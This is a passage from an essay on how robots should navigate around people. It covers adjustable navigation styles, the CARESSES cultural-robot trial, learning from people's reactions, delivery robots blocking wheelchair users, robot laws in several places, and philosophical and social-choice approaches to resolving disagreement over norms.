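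A feasibility layer then changes the path to the closest one that the robot can drive within its speed and acceleration limits and that leaves a gap of about 15 cm around each person. If it finds no such path, the robot stops. The layer works the same way at every setting, so an operator can't turn off collision avoidance by choosing a pushier one. This resembles the division that Turiel's questions suggested, with a fixed rule against driving into people and adjustable rules for manners. The layer doesn't guarantee safety, because it assumes that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. But without it, successful trips at the neutral setting fell from 96 to 70 per cent, and 4 per cent ended in a collision.

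In 500 simulated scenes, each setting changed the behaviour it was meant to change:

| Setting | What the researchers measured | At −1 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Average distance to the nearest person | 2.27 m | 3.28 m |
| Passing side | Side bias, from −1 (always left) to 1 (always right) | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Yielding | Time spent less than 1.5 seconds from a collision | 1.03% | 0.19% |
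| Groups | Time spent between people moving together | 20.0% | 7.5% |

But the settings interfere with each other. A café owner might want a robot that squeezes past individuals but never cuts through a group. When Schaible and colleagues set distance to −1 and group deference to 1, the robot spent 17.2 per cent of its time between people who were together, barely less than the 18.0 per cent at neutral settings. With all four settings at 1, the side bias fell from 0.76 to 0.41. An operator would have to test each combination before relying on it.

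The simulated pedestrians also didn't respond to the robot. The researchers reproduced the different styles on a real wheeled robot, but they didn't ask people nearby what they thought. The results show that the settings change the robot's path, but not that anyone finds the new path more considerate.

Whoever runs the robot controls the settings. A hospital could choose a more cautious style at night, a change that a network trained on daytime ratings could not make by itself. A delivery company could also reduce yielding to save time, and the people who then had to step aside could not change the setting. Explicit settings at least make the choice visible, so a city could require a minimum level of yielding as a condition of a permit, and an inspector could check it.

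### Starting from a culture

One setting for a whole care home can't suit every resident. The CARESSES project, a collaboration between Europe and Japan that began in 2017, tried to give robots a better starting point for each person. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) describes a robot that first relies on general knowledge about the person's cultural group, then revises it as the person expresses preferences.

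Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, propose taking the general knowledge from experts in transcultural nursing and from Geert Hofstede's six scales, which score countries from 0 to 100 on traits such as individualism. In one of their invented examples, a robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old from Cyprus. It hugs her, then asks whether she would prefer to be called Kyria Maria, a respectful Greek form of address, and she says she would. Asking makes it easy for her to correct a wrong guess about her name. But the robot hugged her without asking, because of what it knows about Greek Cypriots, although she has lived in Britain since she was 20.

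*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea with 33 care-home residents, of whom 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Twelve spent up to 18 hours over two weeks with a Pepper robot that knew their cultural background. It opened with a suitable greeting and likely topics, such as football for an English resident, and began to personalise its conversation in the second week. Another 11 had a control robot that also personalised in the second week but started from a smaller, generic store of knowledge. It might bow to an English resident or ask about Bollywood films. The other ten had no robot.

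| | Cultural robot | Control robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100), before | 83.0 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Emotional wellbeing, after | 89.3 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Perceived cultural competence (0–28), after one week | 20.8 | 19.5 | – |
| Perceived cultural competence, after two weeks | 22.4 | 21.3 | – |

Residents with the cultural robot did significantly better on emotional wellbeing than those with no robot. Much of that gap comes from a 15-point fall among the ten residents without one, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed not to get a robot. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the robot's cultural features from the effect of having a robot at all.

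Comparing the two robots is a better test of the value of cultural knowledge, but the results are much less clear. The cultural robot did better on a measure of how far emotional problems limited people's activities, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). After two weeks, residents rated it only 1.1 points higher than the control robot for cultural competence. With groups this small and scores this varied, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than two times in five. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that the cultural robot's scores improved more overall, but in the published totals the control robot gained slightly more, 1.8 points compared with 1.6.

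The trial also couldn't test cultural norms about movement, because the robots stayed in place and only turned to face people. Researchers put the robot within 3 feet of the resident, who could then say how close it should be.

### Stereotypes and defaults

Using someone's background to predict what they want looks a lot like stereotyping. Bruno and colleagues answer that a culturally competent robot allows for general characteristics taking different forms in different individuals. But their method can also create new assumptions. If an English resident said they liked sumo wrestling, the trial's cultural robot would infer that they might value other parts of Japanese culture too, though they may just like wrestling.

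A mistake like this does little harm, because the resident can say no to a video about kimonos. An assumption that makes the robot leave something out is harder to correct. If a robot assumes that an Indian resident is vegetarian and stops mentioning the lamb on the menu, she may never find out that other residents heard about it.

The reply to the stereotyping charge is that a robot without cultural knowledge still has a default culture. The control robot had to greet people somehow, and a bow is no more neutral than a wave. SoGuDiff's "neutral" distance comes from Hall's observations of Americans. Every robot does start with some assumptions, but that doesn't show that nationality or ethnicity is a good basis for them. That depends on how well they predict what a person prefers. In the rough calculation from the Croatian data, knowing someone's country reduced the typical error in predicting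 their preferred distance by only about 3 cm, a small gain for treating people differently by nationality. Cultural knowledge is more useful for forms of address, where a wrong guess is more noticeable and a right one can please people, as it did Mrs Christou.

The stereotyping charge is much stronger against a robot that guesses a stranger's culture than against one that uses what a resident has volunteered, provided that the robot checks before doing anything as personal as hugging someone. The residents in the trial told the researchers which culture they mainly belonged to. A lobby robot that guesses from someone's face or accent has no such permission and is more likely to be wrong. It also doesn't need to know a person's culture to follow a convention such as keeping left, because the side people walk on depends on the building they are in.

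### Reading reactions

A robot could also ignore a person's background and watch how that person reacts. Jered Vroon and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Perceived Appropriateness of a Robot's Social Positioning Behavior from Non-Verbal Cues*, the experiment in which a robot repeatedly approached 30 people with a spoken message. Neither the robot's distance nor the background noise detectably affected how people rated its behaviour, and the researchers concluded that personal differences mattered more than the context. Thirty people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of distance, but the conclusion fits the wide spread of preferences among Croatians.

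They then trained a classifier to infer people's ratings from how they moved their heads and upper bodies. It did better than chance when it could learn from the same person's other reactions. This is encouraging for a robot that sees the same family every day, but a delivery robot meeting a stranger has no earlier reactions to learn from.

Zhou, Vroon and colleagues (2025), in *PARSNiP*, tested a wider range of bad robot behaviour. Thirty people walked along a path 1.2 metres wide while a robot about 0.9 metres long blocked them, squeezed them to the side, sped up or stopped suddenly. Afterwards they watched the recordings in two-second clips and rated each from −3 (completely inappropriate) to 3 (completely appropriate). They complained most often about being blocked (in 173 clips), followed by being squeezed and sudden changes.

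A model that used only the movements of the person and the robot classified 63 per cent of the clips correctly. Adding its own predictions of the person's emotion and attention raised this to 68 per cent, and replacing those predictions with people's own reports raised it to 79 per cent. A robot wouldn't have those reports, so 68 per cent is the realistic figure. That may be only 8 points better than always choosing the more common category, which could have scored up to 60 per cent. The model's task was to separate ratings of 2 and 3 from everything lower, so its "bad" category included clips that people considered neutral or slightly appropriate.

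Signs of discomfort may differ by culture. Twenty-six of the 30 participants were Dutch, so the dataset can't show whether somebody in Osaka or Lagos who dislikes a robot's approach would move in the same way. Where people consider it rude to show irritation, a robot trained on Dutch reactions might mistake their restraint for approval and keep coming close. Bruno and colleagues say that robots should use cultural knowledge to interpret facial expressions. But robots would then have to classify people by culture, which watching their reactions was supposed to make unnecessary.

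People's bodies also differ in how they can show discomfort. The PARSNiP model uses measurements from people's ankles, wrists and posture, but a wheelchair user can't step aside, and Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive. Eye movements might help in some of these cases, and *SensHRPS* (2025) investigates whether they can reveal when people feel uncomfortable near a tall humanoid.

Even when a robot reads a person's reaction correctly, it may not know what to change. In *Look Further* (2026), people thought better of a delivery robot's movement in a residential hallway when it moved from the centre to the side about eight metres before meeting them. *Point of View* (2026) found that the passing distance seemed to determine how disturbing a robot was, while the timing of its lane change affected how sociable it seemed. A person who frowns because a robot moved over too late may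 not want any more distance, but a robot that can adjust only its distance will learn to leave more room.

A person may also want more distance for reasons unrelated to the robot. In a survey of 70 people reported in *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024), respondents tended to agree that when they are angry, they want others to stand farther away than usual. If this also applies to robots, a distance learned while someone is angry will be too large once they calm down.

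Simulations avoid most of these problems. In Flögel, Fischer and colleagues' *Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024), each simulated person has a personal space whose size the robot can't see. During training, the robot loses points if it enters that space or moves at a different speed from the people around it. Its social reward is

R = (1/M) Σ λᵢRᵢ

where M is the number of people nearby, Rᵢ is the reward from person i and λᵢ is how much that person counts. The robot learns to infer people's personal space from how they move and can then adapt to each of them. But the simulated people always give their feedback, and it is always accurate. The average also means that with ten people around, one person's discomfort counts for only a tenth, unless the engineer raises that person's λ.

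### Three passes in a hotel lobby

Suppose that the robot in the Zagreb hotel can recognise one long-staying guest and wants to learn how much room to leave when it passes him. Before they meet, it gives a 25 per cent chance that he wants 0.7 metres, a 50 per cent chance that he wants 1.1 and a 25 per cent chance that he wants 1.5. These starting beliefs, called a prior, have about the same average and spread as the distances Croatians wanted from strangers. (Those answers were about conversation, so applying them to passing is already a guess.)

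The robot always passes at the average of its current beliefs, so it starts at 1.1 metres. Suppose also that it detects discomfort in 68 per cent of the passes that are too close, and wrongly detects it in 32 per cent of the others.

On the first pass it detects discomfort. It multiplies the probability of each preference by the chance of seeing that sign if the guest had that preference:

0.7 m: 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08

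1.1 m: 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.16

1.5 m: 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17

Dividing each result by their total, 0.41, gives the new probabilities. Suppose the robot detects discomfort again on the second pass but not on the third:

| Pass | Robot's distance | Discomfort detected? | Wants 0.7 m | Wants 1.1 m | Wants 1.5 m | Next distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before meeting | – | – | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.10 m |
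| First | 1.10 m | Yes | 20% | 39% | 41% | 1.19 m |
| Second | 1.19 m | Yes | 13% | 27% | 60% | 1.29 m |
| Third | 1.29 m | No | 20% | 39% | 41% | 1.19 m |

After three reactions the robot has moved only 9 cm, because the third cancelled out the second. A robot that started from Argentina's average would have begun 29 cm closer. So even after several meetings, the starting point can matter more than the evidence, which weakens the argument that a cultural guess is harmless because the robot will soon correct it.

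The calculation also treats each reaction as separate evidence. If the guest frowned twice because he had slept badly, the robot counts one bad night as two pieces of evidence. It can only learn about him if it recognises him, which may mean storing guests' faces. A robot that combines everyone's reactions without recognising anyone ends up with an average again.

### Asking and being corrected

A spoken complaint is much more informative than a frown. If the guest had asked the robot to keep farther away on the first pass, and the robot treated such requests as 95 per cent reliable, it would have increased its distance from 1.10 to 1.43 metres at once. That is nearly four times the change it made after the three silent reactions.

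This is good for the guest, but if the robot keeps one distance for everybody, the guests who speak up will largely determine that distance. They are likely to speak the local language, know that the robot can take instructions and feel entitled to give them. A visitor with dementia may do none of these. The robot could reduce the bias by asking a random sample of guests instead of waiting for complaints.

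But asking also interrupts people, and a robot can make mistakes in how it interrupts. If a question causes q units of annoyance and the answer improves each later meeting by b, asking is worthwhile when there are more than q ÷ b later meetings. A household robot may pass its owner thousands of times, so asking is worthwhile. A delivery robot that stops a stranger to ask how much room she would like will probably annoy her more than if it had passed close to her.

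How a robot should ask can also depend on culture. In another example by Bruno and colleagues, a robot mentions to Mrs Yamada that she could try a video call with her family if she likes, rather than asking her directly. It then watches her face and takes her smile as encouragement. Her smile is real, but someone else might smile out of politeness and hope that the robot drops the subject.

People can also show a robot what they want. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022), users demonstrate their preferred robot paths in virtual reality, and the robot learns them through imitation and trial and error. This suits norms that are hard to put into words, such as whether a robot should drive in front of its owner or behind. Demonstrations take time and equipment, so a household robot's owner might give them, but guests won't. StARS,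 which predicts an individual's ratings, would need less effort from each person, but it wasn't tested on new people.

One household may give too few corrections to train a network. Robots in different homes can share what they learn without pooling the raw data, by a method called federated learning:

1. A server sends every robot the same network.
2. Each robot trains its copy on data from its own home.
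3. The robots send back their networks' weights, but keep the recordings and ratings.
4. The server averages the weights, sends out the result and starts again.

Checker, Churamani and Gunes (2024), in *Federated Learning of Socially Appropriate Agent Behaviours in Simulated Home Environments*, tried this on MANNERS-DB, the dataset of living-room scenes. They divided the training scenes equally between two or ten simulated robots. With simple averaging, the error was 0.468 for two robots and 0.475 for ten, close to the 0.463 that Tjomsland and colleagues reported for a network trained on all its data in one place. The networks and test scenes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that keeping the data at home reduces accuracy only slightly.

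That holds when homes share the same norms. These simulated homes did because all their ratings came from the same crowd, but real households disagree. Suppose five families give vacuuming during dinner a rating of 1 and five give it a 5. In the simplest case, their networks differ only in a constant added to the score for vacuuming. Averaging the weights then gives a score of 3, which is wrong in all ten homes.

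Robots can avoid this by sharing only part of the network, as in Churamani's later model. Checker and colleagues tested a method that keeps a few layers local. It did about as well as simple averaging, but the simulated homes had no local norms for those layers to learn.

Federated learning can also give families that often correct their robots more influence over robots in other homes. The server usually gives more weight to homes with more data, so a family that corrects its robot 50 times a day influences everybody else's robot more than a family that corrects it once a week. The server could give each home equal weight, but a family that never corrects its robot would still contribute no corrections.

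## Whose norms should count when people disagree?

Every way of teaching a robot social norms gives some people more influence than others, and the data can't show who ought to have it. Surveys and recordings can only show that norms vary. For example, people in Singapore and Michigan pass each other on different sides, and two wards of one hospital disagree about the same robot. This variation doesn't establish that every norm is equally good and an engineer may as well pick any of them, because that is an ethical claim.

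### Does disagreement show that no norm is better?

The philosopher James Rachels gave the standard argument against treating disagreement between societies as proof of relativism. In "The Challenge of Cultural Relativism", a chapter of *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), he points out that some societies have believed the earth is flat and others that it is round, yet nobody concludes that it has no shape. Likewise, if two towns disagree about whether wheelchair users should back up for delivery robots, one of the towns may be wrong.

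A relativist can accept this and argue differently. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie asked what best explains moral disagreement. Evidence has not settled moral disputes the way it settled the shape of the earth, and people tend to approve of the way of life they grew up in. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Mackie concluded that there are no objective values, which is a different view from relativism, but relativists can use the same reasoning.

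It is convincing for conventions. People in Singapore who pass on the left are no more correct than people in Michigan who don't. It is less convincing for norms that burden somebody, because people who seem to disagree about values often disagree about facts. In 2026 the mayor of Glendale, California, voted against halting delivery robots in the city. *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*, a local newspaper report by Butcher, quotes him as saying that the robots stop for pedestrians and are "not knocking down disabled people". He evidently agrees with the robots' critics that knocking people down would be wrong, but disagrees with them about what the robots do.

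Relativism alone doesn't settle which norms a robot should follow. If a norm is right only relative to a group, someone still has to choose the group, and a hotel lobby contains several. Relativism also doesn't imply that everyone should tolerate local norms. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that a duty never to interfere with other societies would itself be a norm for every society, and relativists deny that such norms exist. David Wong, a relativist, argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that more than one morality can be true, but that any morality has to serve certain functions, such as making cooperation possible, and that some fail to. A relativist like Wong could still reject a custom that leaves people stranded in traffic.

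### Blocked at the kerb

Ackerman (2019) describes being stranded in this way in *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*. Ackerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, uses a power wheelchair. As she crossed a four-lane street, a Starship delivery robot stood motionless on the far kerb cut, the ramp from the road to the pavement. It was still there when the traffic light turned green, so she climbed the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up.

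The robot hit nobody, and a company that counted collisions or measured how much room its robots left when passing people would have found nothing wrong.

Starship's robots were back on campus four days later, under closer human supervision. Ackerman recounts in *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) that Starship apologised, then retracted the apology the next day and said it was happy to see that she had got around the robot. Strangers accused her of whining and of ruining a good service, and she no longer felt safe on her own campus. People who expect this treatment are less likely to complain, so a robot that learns from complaints will learn little from them.

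Bennett and colleagues also drew on 24 interviews with officials, disabled residents, activists, companies and the workers who look after the vehicles, mainly in Pittsburgh and Seattle. Much of what they heard was about rental bikes and scooters, which caused a similar problem. At eleven one night, a wheelchair user in Seattle found a bike blocking a ramp and had to use the next one, which put her in a lane of moving traffic.

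Blind activists in Seattle eventually changed how the city handled the bikes, but only after the people who had been harmed did a great deal of unpaid work. They spoke at council meetings, and after local news programmes covered the problem, officials invited them to a meeting and asked them, though they were blind, to write their questions on cards. One activist used this blunder to demand spoken questions. Companies later paid for videos, made by disabled people, on where to park. The city audited parking every quarter, penalised companies for bad parking and spent permit fees on parking spaces.

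Later incidents suggest that the problem persists. CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025) reports that Mark Chaney-Gay was trying to overtake a Serve Robotics robot on his mobility scooter. When he moved right, the robot did too, and when he tried the left, it cut in front of him and braked, and they collided. He wasn't injured, but said he would have fallen if he had been on his crutches. Serve explained that the system that predicts where pedestrians want to go, so that the robot can give way, had instead put it in his path. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* mentions a worse case, in which a man in New Jersey suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury after a delivery robot hit his bike.

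However, Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* quotes the official who runs Santa Monica's robot programme as saying that complaints are infrequent, although the company Coco has 50 to 100 robots there. Coco's robots also send the locations of obstacles, such as badly parked scooters, to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The same fleet could therefore help a blind pedestrian and get in a wheelchair user's way.

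Neither the incidents nor the shortage of complaints shows how common the problem is. Incidents reach the news because they are striking, while many people who have to go around a robot won't know whom to tell. A rate, such as the number of wheelchair users blocked per thousand deliveries, would be more useful, but companies and cities don't seem to publish one.

### What the law allows

More than 20 American states class delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget. Pennsylvania's law, Act 106 of 2020, followed model bills backed by Amazon and FedEx and allows robots of up to 550 pounds (about 250 kg). Bennett and colleagues say that pedestrian status brings a right to sue property owners over impassable pavements. A state representative raised Ackerman's experience at a hearing and was told that the state hoped local authorities would ask companies for plans to keep accessible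 areas clear. But those authorities can't override state law if a company's plan is poor.

A robot classed as a pedestrian doesn't have the same rights as a person. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* explains that under Act 106 drivers must yield to robots at crossings, and robots must give way to pedestrians and cyclists. The professor, Carolyn Marvin, regularly stood in front of Uber Eats robots in protest. On 14 October, according to HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*, police handcuffed her and cited her for disorderly conduct. "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she said. Act 106 does give pedestrians priority over robots. The police say she refused to let the robot pass, and she reportedly ignored their instructions to move, so the citation doesn't show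 that a robot has priority over someone who is simply walking.

Since April 2023, Japan's national Road Traffic Act has let remotely operated delivery robots use pavements at up to 6 km/h, provided they give way to pedestrians and their operators notify the authorities first.

City rules range from bans to pilot programmes. Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco limits them to less busy areas, MyJoyOnline reports. Glendale's council changed course twice in one year. It first voted 3–2 to bring back a moratorium. In July it chose to develop rules for a pilot instead, Butcher reports in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. The city manager said that staff had met the operators, studied neighbouring cities' rules and contacted the business community. As the newspaper reports it, his list doesn't include disabled residents. By September the council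 had approved a one-year pilot with two operators and 30 robots each. The city can cancel the agreements without cause at 30 days' notice, according to Butcher in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*.

Vancouver, by contrast, appears to have dropped a proposed pilot of delivery robots. Global News' *Delivery robots could be coming back to Vancouver’s streets* (2026) reports that councillor Mike Klassen proposed the six-month pilot in May. After an election, Maloney (2026) asked the new council to end work on it, citing the privatisation of public space, barriers to accessibility and the effect on local jobs. The request was made in *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*, a motion for the meeting of 18 November. Pravda.ru's *Vancouver City Council authorizes audit into 2026 budget cuts* says that the motion passed with only Klassen against, though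 Pravda.ru is a weak source for Canadian local news.

Chicago's rules differ from ward to ward. The city's pilot is meant to test whether robots can replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", and it ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. La Spata's survey of his ward drew more than 750 responses. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority* reports that nearly 84 per cent were strongly opposed, or 91 per cent when responses from outside the ward were included. Coco said it would stay within its existing area. But one ward's refusal doesn't bind the others, and CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports an expansion in December to three neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents.

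### Six answers

Leibo and colleagues, in their theory of appropriateness, and Francis and colleagues, in their principles for social navigation, both favour following local custom. Local people already know it, so they can predict what the robot will do, and visitors have to adapt to it anyway. But robots may create the custom they are supposed to follow. Josh Robertson, who organised a petition in Chicago, said that he and others "instinctively got out of its way" when a robot came towards them, as people do with any vehicle. If a company then recorded how pedestrians behave, it would find a local custom of making way for robots.

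A defender of custom can reply that dodging out of fear isn't a norm, because on Bicchieri's account people must also believe that others expect it of them. That is fair, but it means that engineers can't identify a custom from people's movements alone. The reply also doesn't justify customs that people think are legitimate but that treat some of them badly. Hurtado and colleagues make this objection to any robot that imitates human conduct, and the experiments on racial avoidance show why it matters.

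If custom is unreliable, the robot could follow the wishes of the person affected. The economist John Harsanyi argued in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) that what is good for someone ultimately depends on that person's own preferences. This suits personal space well, because people in the same country differ so much that each person is the best judge of what is too close. But some wishes are ugly, as when a patient wants the robot to keep people of another race out of the day room. Harsanyi proposed excluding malicious preferences before adding up the rest.

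Decent wishes can still conflict. Suppose a robot saves 1,000 customers a short wait each by stopping on ramps, but this leaves one wheelchair user stuck in the road. If each wait counts as 1 unit of harm and being stuck counts as 500, adding up the harm favours the customers by two to one. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), would compare people's complaints one at a time. A short wait is not as bad as being stuck in the road, so the wheelchair user wins however many customers there are. Most people would probably side with Scanlon here, but they would then be judging by the strength of each person's complaint and not by people's wishes alone.

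Owners and operators have a different claim, based on the need for somebody to answer for the robot. Joanna Bryson argued in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) that robots are tools and that people should remain responsible for what robots do. It seems reasonable that whoever takes the blame should also give the instructions. Companies also appeal to customer choice. Serve's director of government affairs said that robot delivery "is not a mandate" but an option for people who order food, Futurism reports. That is true for the customer, but pedestrians who meet the robot were not offered a choice.

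The usual reply is that owning something has never meant being free to do anything with it. Drivers choose where to go, but they must still obey the speed limit near a school. Limiting the owner's authority in this way makes it easier to accept, but something other than ownership then has to set the limits.

A fixed minimum of safety, access and equal treatment would limit which norms robots could follow when people disagree. Bellon and colleagues come close to this view when they say that ethical and legal norms should apply to every robot, whatever a group's finer customs. The history of kerb cuts is a good argument for such a minimum. As Ackerman recounts, activists in Denver and students in Berkeley campaigned for accessible transport and ramps in the 1970s and won some local victories. But many places went without until the Americans with Disabilities Act made access a national requirement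 in 1990. If access had depended only on local custom or votes, wheelchair users in those places might still not have it.

Critics can object that people disagree about the minimum too. A robot that leaves everybody 80 cm treats people identically, but a wide wheelchair may not fit through. Hurtado and colleagues would answer that treating people differently can be fair when it respects what they need. The rule could then require robots to leave enough room for everyone to get past. Someone still has to decide whether a robot may stand on a ramp for five seconds or not at all, and a minimum of this kind doesn't settle whether a robot should vacuum at nine in the evening.

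Laws in Pennsylvania and Japan require robots to give way to people, which is part of a separate code for robots. A machine loses nothing by waiting, and a single rule for all robots is easy for the public to learn. But robots often yield by stopping, and a stopped robot trapped Ackerman. Serve calls a full stop its robots' fail-safe state. Tu reports that a diner in Miami watched two delivery robots block each other until one backed out. Francis and colleagues compare the general problem to a four-way junction where every driver is cautious and everyone is held up.

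The code could define yielding as leaving people a clear path, so a robot would wait at the back of the pavement until the ramp was free. This is a much better rule than "stop when someone is near". It is also harder to follow, because the robot has to predict where people are going, and that prediction failed in West Hollywood. The rule still doesn't help the person waiting for the delivery.

Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people will go on holding different moral beliefs, so the task is to find principles for AI that they can all accept as fair. Bennett and colleagues similarly call for stronger democratic oversight when cities buy or license such technology. People can put up with a rule they dislike if they had a real say in it, but they often don't get an equal say. An online survey counts only the people who fill it in, and wheelchair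 users are a small minority in almost any ward, so they could lose every vote about how much room robots must leave.

Supporters of a public procedure can reply that a fair one needn't be a simple majority vote. A city could reserve seats for disabled residents, pay them for their time and give them a veto over rules on access. It could also make decisions easy to reverse, as Glendale did with its 30 days' notice. Even so, a procedure can only settle policies in advance, while a robot that meets somebody in a corridor has perhaps two seconds to decide what to do.

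### Three disagreements

Three cases make the six answers easier to compare. In the first, a host's robot serves drinks at dinner. The host loves it, but one guest stiffens whenever it comes within arm's reach. In the second, a robot delivers supplies to a ward at night. The nurses want it to announce itself aloud so that they don't miss a delivery, but most of the patients want to sleep. The third case is Ackerman's.

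| What the robot follows | Uneasy guest | Ward at night | Wheelchair user at the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom of the place | Unclear: guests fit in, but hosts put guests at ease | Stay quiet, if the ward is usually quiet at night | Clear the ramp, if people there normally do |
| Wishes of the person affected | Keep away from the guest | No single answer, because nurses and patients are both affected | Clear the ramp |
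| Owner's or operator's instructions | Carry on serving | Do what the hospital decides | Do what the company programmed |
| Fixed minimum | Either, as long as it is safe | Urgent drugs must arrive, and blind patients must be able to notice the robot | Clear the ramp |
| Always yielding | Keep away from the guest | Give way in the corridor, but no guidance on speech | Clear the ramp, if yielding means leaving a path |
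| Fair procedure | Host and guest talk it over | Staff and patients agree a rule | Clear the ramp, if wheelchair users had a proper say |

The answers differ least in the case of the wheelchair user. A robot could still stay on the ramp if it followed custom, its operator's instructions, the result of a badly run procedure, or a yielding rule that only makes it stop, but even the operators don't defend that. Serve said it designs its robots not to impede people, "in particular those with disabilities", and Starship issued a statement of commitment to disabled people after Ackerman's complaint.

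Everyone can want ramps kept clear and still disagree about how much to give up for it. A company could employ more remote staff, accept slower deliveries or avoid busy crossings altogether. Toronto's ban and Glendale's pilot are both compatible with the view that no robot should block a ramp, but the cities differ over how much risk of a blocked ramp they will accept in return for deliveries.

At the dinner, the robot can put the guest's glass on the table and serve everybody else as before. This is almost no trouble for the host. Sarah Buss thinks manners should show respect, and a host who cares about showing guests respect would give the instruction without being asked. The case is harder if the host has Parkinson's disease and can't carry a tray. The robot is then closer to a mobility aid than a toy, and switching it off is a lot to ask of the host, but it still seems fair to ask the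 host to keep it away from one chair.

People on the ward give different answers, all of them reasonable. Better equipment may remove some of the conflict, since the robot could message the nurse's phone. But a blind patient on the way to the bathroom may want to hear the robot coming while the person in the next bed doesn't, so the ward still needs a way to combine their views.

### Three kinds of pluralism

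*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), which is mainly about language models, distinguishes three ways for an AI system to reflect the views of people who disagree.

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.)
- A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
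- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would.

A chatbot can list three views on whether robots should speak at night, but a robot has to either speak or keep quiet. Overton pluralism is therefore useful only before a robot acts, for instance when it asks a patient whether to clean the floor now or later. Steerable pluralism suits robots better. The SoGuDiff route planner is already steerable, with adjustable settings for distance and yielding, but the ward still has to decide who chooses the settings.

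Distributional pluralism can go badly wrong when a robot acts on it directly. If 60 per cent of people keep left and 40 per cent keep right, a robot that matched them would choose a side at random each time, and nobody could predict which. On the ward, matching people's preferences would mean announcing deliveries on some nights and not on others, though this would at least spread the annoyance among patients. Using distributional pluralism to forecast disagreement is safer. If a model correctly predicts that 20 per cent of patients would object, people on the ward can discuss the objection without having the robot act on it 20 per cent of the time.

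### Putting it to a vote

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Developers who train a model on many people's feedback already combine it, often without thinking much about how. Conitzer and colleagues want them to decide openly who gives feedback, what form it takes, and which rule to use to combine it.

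The rule for combining people's rankings can decide the outcome. Suppose 100 nurses and patients rank three ways for the robot to announce itself at night: speech, a soft chime or a flashing light.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Speech | Chime | Light |
| 35 | Light | Chime | Speech |
| 25 | Chime | Light | Speech |

Three sensible rules produce three different winners from the same rankings. If the option with the most first choices wins, the robot speaks, although 60 people rank speech last. If the ward eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is the chime, and holds a run-off, the chime's 25 supporters move to the light, and the light beats speech by 60 to 40. If the ward compares the options in pairs, the chime wins, because it beats speech by 60 to 40 and the light by 65 to 35.

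The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a developer therefore has to work out which conditions matter most for the job and pick a rule that meets them.

One condition they discuss is independence of clones, meaning that adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't change which option wins. Suppose the ward combines a fixed minimum with a vote, first ruling out the light because blind patients can't see it. The chime then beats speech by 60 to 40. But if the ballot lists a high chime and a low chime, and the chime's supporters split evenly, speech wins under the most-first-choices rule, with 40 votes to 30 for each chime. Whoever writes the ballot could cause this by accident or on purpose. It is a particular risk with robots because software can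 generate dozens of nearly identical paths or settings. Comparing the options in pairs avoids the problem here, since each chime still beats speech by 60 to 40.

Before people can use a voting rule, someone must also decide who votes and how many votes each person gets. Suppose that in a year, 30 nurses each work 150 nights on the ward and 1,000 patients each stay three nights. If each person gets one vote, the patients easily outnumber the nurses, but if each person gets one vote per night on the ward, the nurses have 4,500 votes and the patients have 3,000.

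It is even less clear who should vote on the norms for a pavement. La Spata reported responses from his own ward separately from those from outside, as is normal for a ward's representative. But a wheelchair user who lives in the next ward and travels through La Spata's every morning to get to work has more at stake in where the robots stop than a resident who drives.
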